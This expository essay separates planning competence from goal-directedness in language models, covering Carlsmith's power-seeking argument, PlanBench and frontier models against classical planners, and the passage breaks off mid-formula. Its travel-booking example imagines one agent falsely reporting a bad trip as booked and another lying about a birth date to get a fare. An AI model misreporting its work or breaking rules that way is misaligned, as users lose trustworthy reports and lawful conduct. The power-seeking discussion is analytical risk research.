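# Planning competence and goal-directedness in language models: what has been measured, and which tracks risk

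## The ability to plan and the tendency to pursue a given goal

Language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. Companies now also run them as agents that search the web, edit files, fill in forms and pay for things, over many steps, to reach a goal that a person has typed in. How well an agent does depends at least on whether the model can work out a series of steps that would reach the goal, and on how much of its ability it uses on the task.

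Researchers measure planning competence and goal-directedness separately. *Planning competence* is how well a model can construct a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal from a stated starting point. *Goal-directedness* is how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a given goal. Arguments about dangerous AI tend to combine the two by describing systems that plan in pursuit of goals, so a reader can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about the other.

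### Capability and propensity

Planning competence is a capability, and goal-directedness is a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. More precisely, a capability is what a system can do when it tries and is well set up to succeed, and a propensity is what it tends to do when it has several options.

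Evaluators cannot observe a capability directly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is demonstrating it successfully. Barring luck, a good performance proves competence, but a bad one may mean either that the model lacks the capability or that it did not use it.

The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in mental testing, which gives the chance that a test-taker gets an item right:

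P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, a sets how sharply the odds change around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, L and U are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the item, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. Performance falls if the tendency is too weak or too strong. The paper's example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500. The middle option is worth most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5). A reckless chooser goes for the 500 and a timid one takes the 10, and neither mistake comes from bad arithmetic. As U goes to infinity, the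 second formula becomes the first, so a capability is mathematically the special case of a tendency in which the suitable range has no upper limit.

Whether a model can be too goal-directed depends on how success is defined. If success means only reaching the goal, more goal-directedness is better, and it looks like a capability. But if success means doing what the user would have wanted all things considered, there is a limit to how much is desirable, because some ways of reaching a goal are unacceptable.

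Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their model on six families of language models whose tendencies they had raised or lowered. Capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either alone, but the gain was not general. Romero and colleagues later tied it to the tendency to answer without knowing, on tests where half the questions had no answer in the supplied text.

The science of propensities is also much younger than that of capabilities. Romero and colleagues offer scales for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and need for power, but none for goal-directedness. The closest are conscientiousness and need for achievement. They had one model write test items for a particular range on a seven-level scale, and another model rate the items without seeing the intended range. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends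 for 83.2%.

### Assigned and unassigned goals

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The score is roughly what a model achieved divided by what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. A model with poor abilities can therefore be fully goal-directed and still do the task badly.

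An *assigned goal* is one stated in the instructions a model receives. An *unassigned goal* is one the model pursues without being instructed to, such as one it acquired in training. Everitt and colleagues measure directedness towards assigned goals only, and they acknowledge this limitation. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and may also train them to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model strongly inclined to finish promptly will appear weakly goal-directed on a task that rewards patience, even though it may be strongly pursuing a goal the tester didn't assign.

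So a model is "slack" only relative to some goal, when its behavior doesn't show abilities it demonstrably has. The term doesn't imply boredom or any other feeling.

### Where arguments about risk join the two

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a careful, six-premise version of the argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. The first premise is that people will become able to build systems with advanced capability, "agentic planning" and strategic awareness (an understanding of what gaining power over people would make possible). The rest concern the incentives to build such systems, the difficulty of building ones that do not seek power in unintended ways, and what happens if some of them do. Planning matters to the argument because power is useful for a very wide range of objectives, so a system that chooses its actions by their consequences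 has a reason to seek power even if power was never its aim.

Carlsmith defines agentic planners as systems that "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives" and do so "on the basis of models of the world". This definition includes both an ability and a disposition.

In Carlsmith's definition, "make plans" describes an ability, and it is the part that planning competence covers. "Models of the world" also describes an ability, since a system can't choose a route by where it leads without some representation of what leads where. "In pursuit of objectives" describes a disposition, because it concerns what the plans are for, and a system could have every skill in the definition and lack this. "Execute" involves both, since carrying out a plan takes skill when a payment fails or a seat sells out, but the system also has to act on the plan. Strictly, "on the basis of" involves both too,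 because a system might have a good model of the world and not use it. Carlsmith requires that a system makes and executes plans; if the definition said "can make and execute", most of it would be about ability.

Carlsmith's examples support this reading. The central example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A system that merely generates plans does not qualify. For instance, a language model that completes a prompt asking for an excellent business plan has shown only that it can write a plan, unless it produces the text in order to promote some objective. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does qualify, although it acts only within the game. Carlsmith doesn't require any particular internal machinery, only something close enough to planning that one can predict the system's behaviour by treating it as a planner.

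The definition doesn't specify where the objectives come from. Carlsmith says in a footnote that something can be an agentic planner once it has a task, even if it has no other ongoing aims. A travel assistant that pursues a booking and has no goals afterwards would count, and so would a system with a lasting aim that nobody gave it.

In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith separates the conditions that were previously grouped together. "Agentic planning" now means only the ability to search over plans, choose among them and execute them. Two further conditions are that planning actually drives the system's behaviour in a given case, and that the system sticks to its plan long enough to complete it. A person who resolves to go to the gym every day but soon stops fails the second of these. Carlsmith treats what the system cares about, and over what stretch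 of time, under another heading. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet the conditions on planning and follow-through, at least in weak forms.

The conditions on driving and sticking are near neighbours of goal-directedness, though I would be wrong to treat them as the same thing.

Everitt and colleagues ask how much of its ability a model used, while Carlsmith asks what produced the behaviour. These questions differ because a well-trained habit can use a lot of ability without any planning.

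Official assessments also distinguish between what systems can do and what they tend to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives two requirements for commonly discussed loss-of-control scenarios: systems must have markedly greater capabilities, including autonomous planning, and must use them in ways that undermine control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that experts disagree on which combination or level of capabilities would be needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the second requirement to the study of propensities, meaning how often and why systems use such capabilities. A planning score is evidence about only the first requirement.

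### One trip, four agents

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a trip from Porto to Tartu, Estonia, that arrives by Thursday evening and costs at most 400 euros. The cheapest flight leaves at 13:00 and takes seven hours, including a connection. Estonia is two hours ahead of Portugal, so the flight lands in Tallinn at 22:00 local time, after the last coach to Tartu has left at 21:20. An earlier route through Riga costs more but stays within the budget and arrives at 19:00.

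An agent that is able and trying compares the routes, looks up the coaches, sees that the Tallinn connection fails and books Riga.

An agent that can plan well but makes little effort to pursue the goal could have done all of that. Instead, it books the cheapest flight on the first page of results without checking the coach timetable and reports that the trip is booked, so the traveller has to spend Thursday night in Tallinn.

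An agent that is unable but trying opens forty timetables and checks its work twice. But it adds seven hours to 13:00 without accounting for the time difference, and concludes that the traveller will land at 20:00 with eighty minutes to spare. It therefore books Tallinn, the cheaper option. The traveller ends up with the same ticket as in the previous case and spends the night in the same city.

The agent that is unable and slack also takes the first result, and would have got the sum wrong had it attempted it.

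If these four agents are scored only by whether the traveller arrived on time, the result is one success and three identical failures. Averaging over many trips doesn't separate ability from effort either. A model that gets 60 trips out of 100 right might be able to do all of them but put too little effort into 40, or it might try its hardest on every trip and be capable of only the easier 60.

A second measurement does help. The evaluator asks each agent, as a separate small question, what time it is in Tallinn at the end of a seven-hour journey that left Porto at 13:00.

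| Agent | Whole trip | Time question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Able, trying | On time | Right |
| Able, slack | A day late | Right |
| Unable, trying | A day late | Wrong |
| Unable, slack | A day late | Wrong |

The second and third agents can now be distinguished, but the last two still can't. Distinguishing those would require looking at effort, such as how many timetables each agent opened or whether it tried again after a setback. An agent that made so little effort that it guessed at the small question would also be mistaken for one that lacked the ability.

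The two agents need different fixes. The slack agent may only need to be told to check the connection, but the other would keep getting the arithmetic wrong even if told to check harder, so it needs a time-zone calculator. The difference also matters for risk, because a single instruction may be enough to make a model use an ability it hasn't been using. People disagree, though, about whether ability or tendency should be watched more closely.

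### Which goal, and by what means

Both quantities can be high in an agent that nobody should trust with a credit card.

The first question is which goal the agent pursues. Carlsmith distinguishes failures of competence from failures of objectives using the example of a system meant to make money on the stock market. If the system tries to make money but misjudges a share price, its behaviour is unintended because of a failure of competence. Carlsmith reserves the word "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that comes from problems with the objectives themselves, and such behaviour typically looks competent. The agent that forgot the time difference also failed in competence. An agent that quietly favours one airline because its training happened to reward that would be misaligned, even if it planned well.

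A system with the wrong objective may still do excellent work because doing so is currently useful to it. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats task success as weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable. The paper also distinguishes whether a system pursues goals from which goals it pursues.

An agent can also plan well and pursue its assigned goal with full effort while breaking rules along the way. Suppose the Riga route had cost 430 euros, and an agent got it under 400 by entering a false date of birth to claim a youth fare. The agent lacks what Carlsmith's later essay calls "inhibition", which is how averse a system is to the things it would have to do to reach its goal, such as lying or stealing.

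The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act, lists long-horizon planning as a capability. Its separate list of propensities includes misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, and a single entry that groups "goal-pursuing" with harmful resistance to goal modification and "power-seeking". This grouping suggests that the drafters used "goal-pursuing" to mean something more stubborn than diligence in a task such as making a booking.

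It is less clear whether respect for rules is a separate quantity or just a limit on goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues lean towards the second view. They write that many ethical principles rely on partial goal-directedness, and give the example that making money is good but not by fraud. The choice affects measurement. An honest agent that reports that no fare under 400 euros exists has failed to reach its assigned goal, although it had the ability to reach it. A score that counts only the goal would rate it the same as an agent that didn't try.

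## Planning tests with machine-checked plans

Planning competence is easier to measure than goal-directedness because, in a simple enough world, a computer program can check whether a plan works. Researchers in automated planning, a field of AI much older than language models, have built such worlds for decades. Since 2022 they have used them to test language models, and the results have changed a great deal.

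### What a planning task consists of

The simplest kind of test is a *classical planning task*. It has a set of facts that can each be true or false, such as "block A is on the table", and a state specifies which of them are true. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can be taken, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The task also has a starting state and a goal, usually a few facts that should be true at the end. Only actions change the state, and their effects don't depend on chance.

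Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, write a task as P = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain (the facts and the actions), I is the initial state and G is the goal. If s is the set of facts that are true now, an action a is allowed when all its preconditions are in s, and taking it leads to the state

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) holds the facts it makes false and add(a) the facts it makes true. A *valid plan* is a sequence in which every action is allowed when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal.

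Researchers write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language that dates from 1998. Each task is described in two files. The domain file lists the kinds of object, the relations that can hold between them, and the actions, with variables in place of specific objects. The task file names the actual objects and gives the starting state and the goal. The same domain file can therefore be used for a task with three blocks or three hundred.

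The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which one hand moves blocks around a table, one at a time. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block or unstack it from one. It can only take hold of a block that is "clear", meaning that nothing lies on top of it. In PDDL, stacking looks like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
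  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The question marks indicate variables. To stack x on y, the hand must be holding x, and y must be clear. Afterwards x is on y, x is clear and the hand is empty, but y is no longer clear.

Suppose block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions achieve it:

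| Step | Action | What must be true first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds A |
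| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, B is on C |

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions, one to grasp the block and one to release it.

The goal has two parts, and achieving either one first means undoing it later, so a planner has to consider both before it commits to anything. Suppose the hand moves C out of the way and then stacks A on B. That completes the first part in four actions, but the hand can't then lift B onto C without taking A off again. If the hand starts with the second part instead, it can put B straight onto C in two actions, but C is still on A, which leaves A at the bottom of a tower of three. Textbooks call this problem the Sussman anomaly.

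Larger problems have many more such conflicts and far more states to search. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, five have 501 and ten have about 59 million, so a program that tries every possibility soon runs out of time.

### How a validator checks a plan

A validator is a program that simulates a plan one action at a time. The standard one is VAL. It begins with the starting state, checks the preconditions of the first action, updates the facts, and moves on to the next action. At the end it compares the final state with the goal. Given the plan that stacks A on B first and then picks up B, VAL would accept the first four actions and reject the fifth, because B isn't clear.

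A plan can differ from the reference answer and still pass. The shortest solution to one PlanBench problem has four actions. GPT-4 wrote a plan with six, two of which moved a red block unnecessarily, and it still counted as a success.

The scoring is otherwise strict. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), a single malformed or forbidden action, or an unmet goal, makes the whole plan a failure. This matters a lot for long plans, because a model that got each action right 99% of the time would produce a valid 200-step plan only about 13% of the time. The paper counts refusals separately from invalid plans, which is sensible because a model that declines to answer hasn't shown whether it can plan.

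### PlanBench and the thesis that language models can't plan

Computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University created PlanBench. The group began testing GPT-3 in the summer of 2022. Kambhampati (2024) recalls in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that most claims that language models could reason were still anecdotal at that time.

The main test set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The prompt gives the rules in plain English, then one solved problem, then a new one for the model to solve. InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, solved 41 of the 600 (6.8%). GPT-4 solved 206 (34.3%).

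GPT-4's failures didn't look like those of a system that searches for plans. Problems with short solutions weren't reliably easier for it than problems with long ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also rescored its plans under relaxed rules, where every action was always allowed and any fact that was true stayed true. Many plans still failed, which means they lacked actions needed to reach the goal.

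The group also disguised the problems. An *obfuscated task* has the same structure as the original, but misleading words or random strings replace its meaningful names. In the version called Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block is called "attack", putting it down is "succumb", and an empty hand is "harmony". "Block C is on block B" becomes "object C craves object B". A conventional planning program treats names as arbitrary labels, so the disguise doesn't affect it. But GPT-4's score fell from 206 to 26 with misleading words and to 12 with random strings.

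Kambhampati concluded that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they reconstruct text similar to their training data rather than drawing logical inferences. Familiar names make the right text easier to retrieve, so removing them should make a model plan worse if it relies on retrieval, but not if it reasons.

The group argued for this as a general position in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were free of errors and reached the goal. The group also argued that language models can't do principled reasoning, because they spend the same amount of time on each token (a word or piece of a word) they produce, however hard the question.

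They also offered an explanation for why other researchers had reached the opposite conclusion. Planning requires knowledge of the available actions, which language models have plenty of, and the ability to combine those actions when they interfere with one another. A model's wedding plan can look excellent to a reader who will never carry it out, because the conflicts only show up in execution. The models could not find their own mistakes either. When GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to graph-colouring puzzles, its results got worse because it rejected correct answers along with wrong ones. The group's remedy was LLM-Modulo, a loop in which the model proposes plans and a reliable external program checks them and sends back the errors.

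This argument was strong when applied to GPT-4. The group gave GPT-4 a full dictionary from the disguised terms back to blocks and hands, and it still solved only 10% of the problems, although it could solve about a third of them in their plain form. This result counts against the objection that misleading names might confuse even a system that can plan, as they might confuse a person.

The argument from constant time was weaker, because a model can spend more tokens on harder problems by writing out intermediate steps. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection in a footnote and replied that writing out steps changes the nature of the prompt or the training. That is true, but it limits the argument to models that answer directly, and AI companies were about to release models that write out steps first.

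### The 2024 test of o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early *reasoning model*, a language model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, published about a week later, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it on PlanBench. For comparison they also ran Fast Downward, a conventional planner that works on any PDDL domain. Before o1-preview, the best score on the plain problems was 62.6%, from Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, and no model had reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld.

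| 600 problems, 3 to 5 blocks | o1-preview solved | Average time | Fast Downward solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.8% | 40 s | 100% | 0.27 s |
| Misleading words | 52.8% | 83 s | 100% | 0.27 s |
| Random strings | 37.3% | 111 s | 100% | 0.27 s |

The last row is the most informative because the group generated those random strings for this test, so they couldn't have been in o1-preview's training data. GPT-4 had solved only 2% of the problems in PlanBench's own random-string version. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that o1 was different. They described earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner.

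The improvement was limited. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%, even though the problems were not disguised. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

Another test used 100 problems whose goals were impossible. Practical agents need to recognise when no plan will work so that they can honestly report, for example, that no fare under 400 euros exists. o1-preview correctly identified 27% of the problems as impossible. For 54% it gave a complete plan that couldn't work, and for the rest it returned an empty plan without explanation. One of its justifications was that A was "on" C because A was on B and B was on C. On problems with random strings, it also wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

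Solving a hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview, $1.80 with GPT-4, and essentially nothing with Fast Downward on a personal computer. Fast Downward also guarantees that its answers are correct, so it was the better choice for anyone who only needed to stack blocks. But cost has little bearing on whether the model can produce a plan, and on that question the test was already evidence against the strong form of Kambhampati's thesis.

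### Frontier models against the best planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; revised in May 2026 to include newer models) uses a much harder test. It has 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. Its Blocksworld problems can have up to 477 blocks and solutions more than 1,000 steps long, compared with at most 5 blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench.

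Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. VAL checked every plan. The conventional planners were LAMA, a common baseline, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. They had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

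The main measure was *coverage*, the number of tasks for which a system finds a valid plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, while DecStar solved 227 and LAMA 204. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 157. The ability is recent, since OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-3.5 solved none. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's improvement to its training on problems that require reasoning.

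They then replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, GPT-5 solved 152, and GPT-4.1 solved none. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 had the largest proportional drop, from 157 tasks to 93.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5, plain | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stack blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
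| Childsnack (serve sandwiches, minding allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (paint a pattern with robots) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (gather samples on a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages by vehicle) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
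| All 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini leads Scorpion Maidu by 36 tasks in Childsnack and Spanner combined but trails it by 25 across the other six domains, so its overall lead depends on which domains are in the test. A user who picked the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini. Chance also affects the scores, because each model had only one attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with real ones, and its predecessor Gemini 3 Pro did the same in Blocksworld. Random names are unlikely to have helped, so differences of a few tasks per domain are probably noise. Overall, the best model is about level with the best planners, but it is clearly behind them in some domains.

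Those domains are mainly Rovers, Sokoban and Miconic. In Sokoban the agent can push boxes but can't pull them, so it has to look ahead to avoid pushing a box into a corner and making the task unsolvable. All three planners solved all 45 Miconic tasks, and Gemini's failures there probably have more to do with plan length than with looking ahead, since a lift may have 470 passengers to deliver. The models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions, as in Childsnack and Spanner.

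Several valid plans ran to more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps in Miconic. Earlier models couldn't keep track of even short sequences, so this is a large improvement in accuracy, though not necessarily in search. Gemini often solved Blocksworld tasks by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. That routine works for any number of blocks and avoids the conflict in the three-block example, but it takes extra moves. The test accepted any valid plan, regardless of length. Corrêa and colleagues say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

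Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's intermediate reasoning, which Google makes visible to users, and found that the model often recognised a disguised domain from its structure alone. For instance, it identified a grid with objects to push as Sokoban, although every name was gibberish. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. It may therefore have used familiar strategies in half of the disguised domains.

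Recognition doesn't seem to explain the score, though. The number of tasks Gemini solved fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised, and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. If its success had depended on recognising the puzzle, the second drop should have been much larger.

This comparison relies on Gemini's written reasoning to show what it recognised, and Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn against treating such text as showing how a model reaches its answer. A model could in principle benefit from a resemblance that its written reasoning never mentions. But that would have to happen in all four unrecognised domains, and it's hard to see why the reasoning would still mention the resemblance in the other four.

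The models still need far more computing resources than conventional planners. A conventional planner runs on one processor core and typically solves a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro could plan without meaningful names on the obfuscated tasks, but only by writing far more intermediate reasoning, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens.

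### Newer results and the sceptics' remaining case

GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, has done even better on some problems. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) compares it with conventional planners on 48 problems in Blocksworld and 48 in Grippers, where robots carry objects between rooms. GPT-5.2 solved all 96, taking about 102 seconds each on average. Fast Downward, which had solved every problem in the 2024 comparison, solved 13 in Blocksworld and 7 in Grippers within a five-minute limit.

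The researchers chose these problems because they were hard for conventional planners. Both domains also have simple routines that work at any size, which favours a system that knows the routine over one that has to search. The comparison is therefore not a fair contest in general, and the paper doesn't claim it is. Still, the models of 2023 were far from able to follow a routine without error on problems this large.

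*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, 2026) reports weaker results. It tests the components of planning, such as identifying the actions that are possible in a given state, and with a few exceptions, the models scored below 65%. It seems odd that a model could write hundreds of permitted actions in a row but not identify which actions are permitted. One possible explanation is that the studies used different models. Another is that a plan needs only one suitable action at each step, and finding one is easier than finding them all. Planning may also involve more than one ability, as *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) argues.

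Kambhampati's questions have also changed. *Reasoning Models and Planning*, Audible's listing for an April 2026 podcast interview, describes o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as having moved the verifier into training. In LLM-Modulo, an external program checked a model's plans while the model was in use. During training, a checker can reward the answers that pass, so the model learns to produce more of them. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL this way. The interview's topics include whether the result is reasoning or a kind of retrieval from practised cases.

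This objection is better than the original, and Corrêa and colleagues' results don't fully answer it. Their tasks were new, but the domains had been public since 2023. Random names hide a domain's vocabulary but leave its structure intact. Outsiders don't know what planning problems the companies used in training. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* cites recent studies in which models transferred poorly to domains they hadn't trained on. A decisive test would need domains with unfamiliar structure as well as unfamiliar names.

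A plan that works counts as planning competence even if the model produced it by a practised routine, so the claim that language models can't produce working plans is no longer tenable. But predicting how a model will do in a situation unlike any it has practised requires knowing how it got its score, and there the sceptics' doubts are still reasonable.

In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Kambhampati joked that if GPT-4 ever went rogue, people could stop it by giving it a simple planning problem. GPT-4 really was that bad at such problems, but people can no longer take reassurance from that weakness.

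### What the tests leave out

In all the PDDL tests, the file describes everything relevant about the world. A PDDL version of the trip from Porto to Tartu would have to include every departure, the coach timetable and the time difference. The agent that booked the bad connection because it never checked the coaches would already have had the coach times. The tests therefore don't measure how well a model finds out what the situation is and which facts matter, which is much of the difficulty of real planning.

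*Plan-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark despite its name, gives some idea of how much results can change when a model has to work out the situation from images. In the multi-step planning category, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had matched the best planners on written descriptions, scored 43.9%. These scores aren't directly comparable with coverage on PDDL tasks because the problems are different.

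The file also contains the goal. A model's score therefore measures how well it can plan for a goal someone else supplied, and doesn't measure which goals it would pursue on its own, or whether it would pursue any. Fast Downward solved all 600 PlanBench problems in about a quarter of a second each, but it does nothing until someone runs it. In Carlsmith's terms, it makes plans, but it doesn't have objectives and execute plans in pursuit of them.

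Finally, the plans are only simulated. VAL assumes that every action has exactly its stated effect, whereas a real agent observes what happened and changes its plan when, for example, a payment fails. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gets closer to this by giving agents a task in ordinary language and checking each action they take against a hidden PDDL version. The paper argues that with a large enough budget, planning while acting is never harder than planning in advance, because the agent can always retrieve the task description, make a full plan and follow it. That holds when the description is complete, but it wouldn't hold for an agent that learns its coach is cancelled only when it reaches the station.

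The tests also don't measure how hard a model tries, so a failed task doesn't prove a lack of ability. Corrêa and colleagues ran the models with largely default settings and one attempt per task, and Gemini sometimes ran into its token limit. It solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, so it can solve at least a third of them, but it's unclear how many of the other 30 it could have solved if it had kept going.

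## Experiments that take planning performance apart

A validator can show which action broke a plan, but not why the model wrote that action. The model may be unable to solve the problem, it may know the solution but make a mistake while writing it out, or it may have stopped working too soon. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by supplying part of the solution to see whether the score improves, and by measuring how much reasoning a model writes before it answers.

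### Judging single actions and surveying what can be reached

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* looks for separate abilities that contribute to a planning score. It uses ACPBench Hard, the test of planning components on which most models scored below 65%. The test has 130 questions of each of eight kinds. Some concern a single step, such as what a given action changes. Others concern everything that could happen from the starting state onwards: whether a fact can ever become true, whether an action can ever become possible, and which facts are *landmarks*, meaning they must be true at some point in every valid plan.

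The method comes from mental testing. If one ability lay behind all eight kinds of question, a model that beat another on one kind should tend to beat it on the rest, and questions would differ only in difficulty. The researchers compared this assumption with versions that had two, three or four abilities. They also tried two ways of combining abilities. In one, the abilities add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. In the other, the chances multiply:

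P(success) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

As before, θ is ability, b is difficulty and σ is the S-shaped curve. Suppose a question needs two abilities, and a model has a 95% chance of managing the part that needs the first and a 20% chance of managing the part that needs the second. Its overall chance is the product of the two, 19%, and improving the first ability cannot raise it above 20%.

The version with two abilities multiplied together gave the best balance of fit and simplicity, but it predicted only slightly more held-out answers correctly than the version with a single ability (86.1% against 84.7%).

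The first ability is judging single actions and their effects, and the second is surveying what can be reached. Larger models were much better at judging actions but hardly better at surveying (the coefficients for model size were +4.34 and +0.07). Step-by-step reasoning raised the first ability by 1.81 and lowered the second by 0.39. Since more reasoning didn't help with surveying, the weakness there looks more like a missing ability than a result of too little reasoning.

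The researchers then tested this directly on Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In one condition, a conventional planner computed what could be reached, and the researchers put the result in the prompt. In another, the model had to write a program to compute what could be reached.

| Question (130 of each) | Model reasons alone | Survey supplied | Model writes its own survey program |
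|---|---|---|---|
| Can this fact become true? | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% |
| Which fact is a landmark? | 53.8% | 52.3% | 22.3% |
| Can this action become possible? | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

On the first kind of question, the model could use a survey it was given but couldn't produce one itself, because most of its programs described the problem wrongly or listed the wrong states. The survey's content mattered, since irrelevant text of the same length made no difference and a deliberately misleading survey cut accuracy by about 23 percentage points. Google's Gemma-4-12B showed the same pattern, scoring 46.9% alone, 66.2% with the survey and 16.9% with its own program. But about half of Gemma's attempts to write a program used up its whole reasoning allowance, so some of those failures may be due to that limit.

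The survey helped little with the other two kinds of question. That makes sense for landmarks, because knowing what can be reached doesn't show which steps are unavoidable. It's less clear why the survey didn't help more with actions. The experiment therefore supports the missing-survey explanation for only one of the three kinds of question. It tested only open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that the strongest models have the same weakness.

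The study helps explain why a model might write hundreds of permitted actions in a row and still do badly when asked to list the permitted ones. Models listed all the permitted actions correctly only 15.5% of the time, but answered yes-or-no questions about them correctly about 82% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no questions, but the gap is still large.

Models sometimes gave wrong answers even when they had the relevant information. The researchers trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. It was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own stated judgements were right 50% of the time.

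### Execution with the plan supplied

A model can also fail when it has the right plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed planning from the task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary contains all the knowledge needed, so the task tests only execution.

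Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of getting t steps right is pᵗ, and its success rate falls to s after about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

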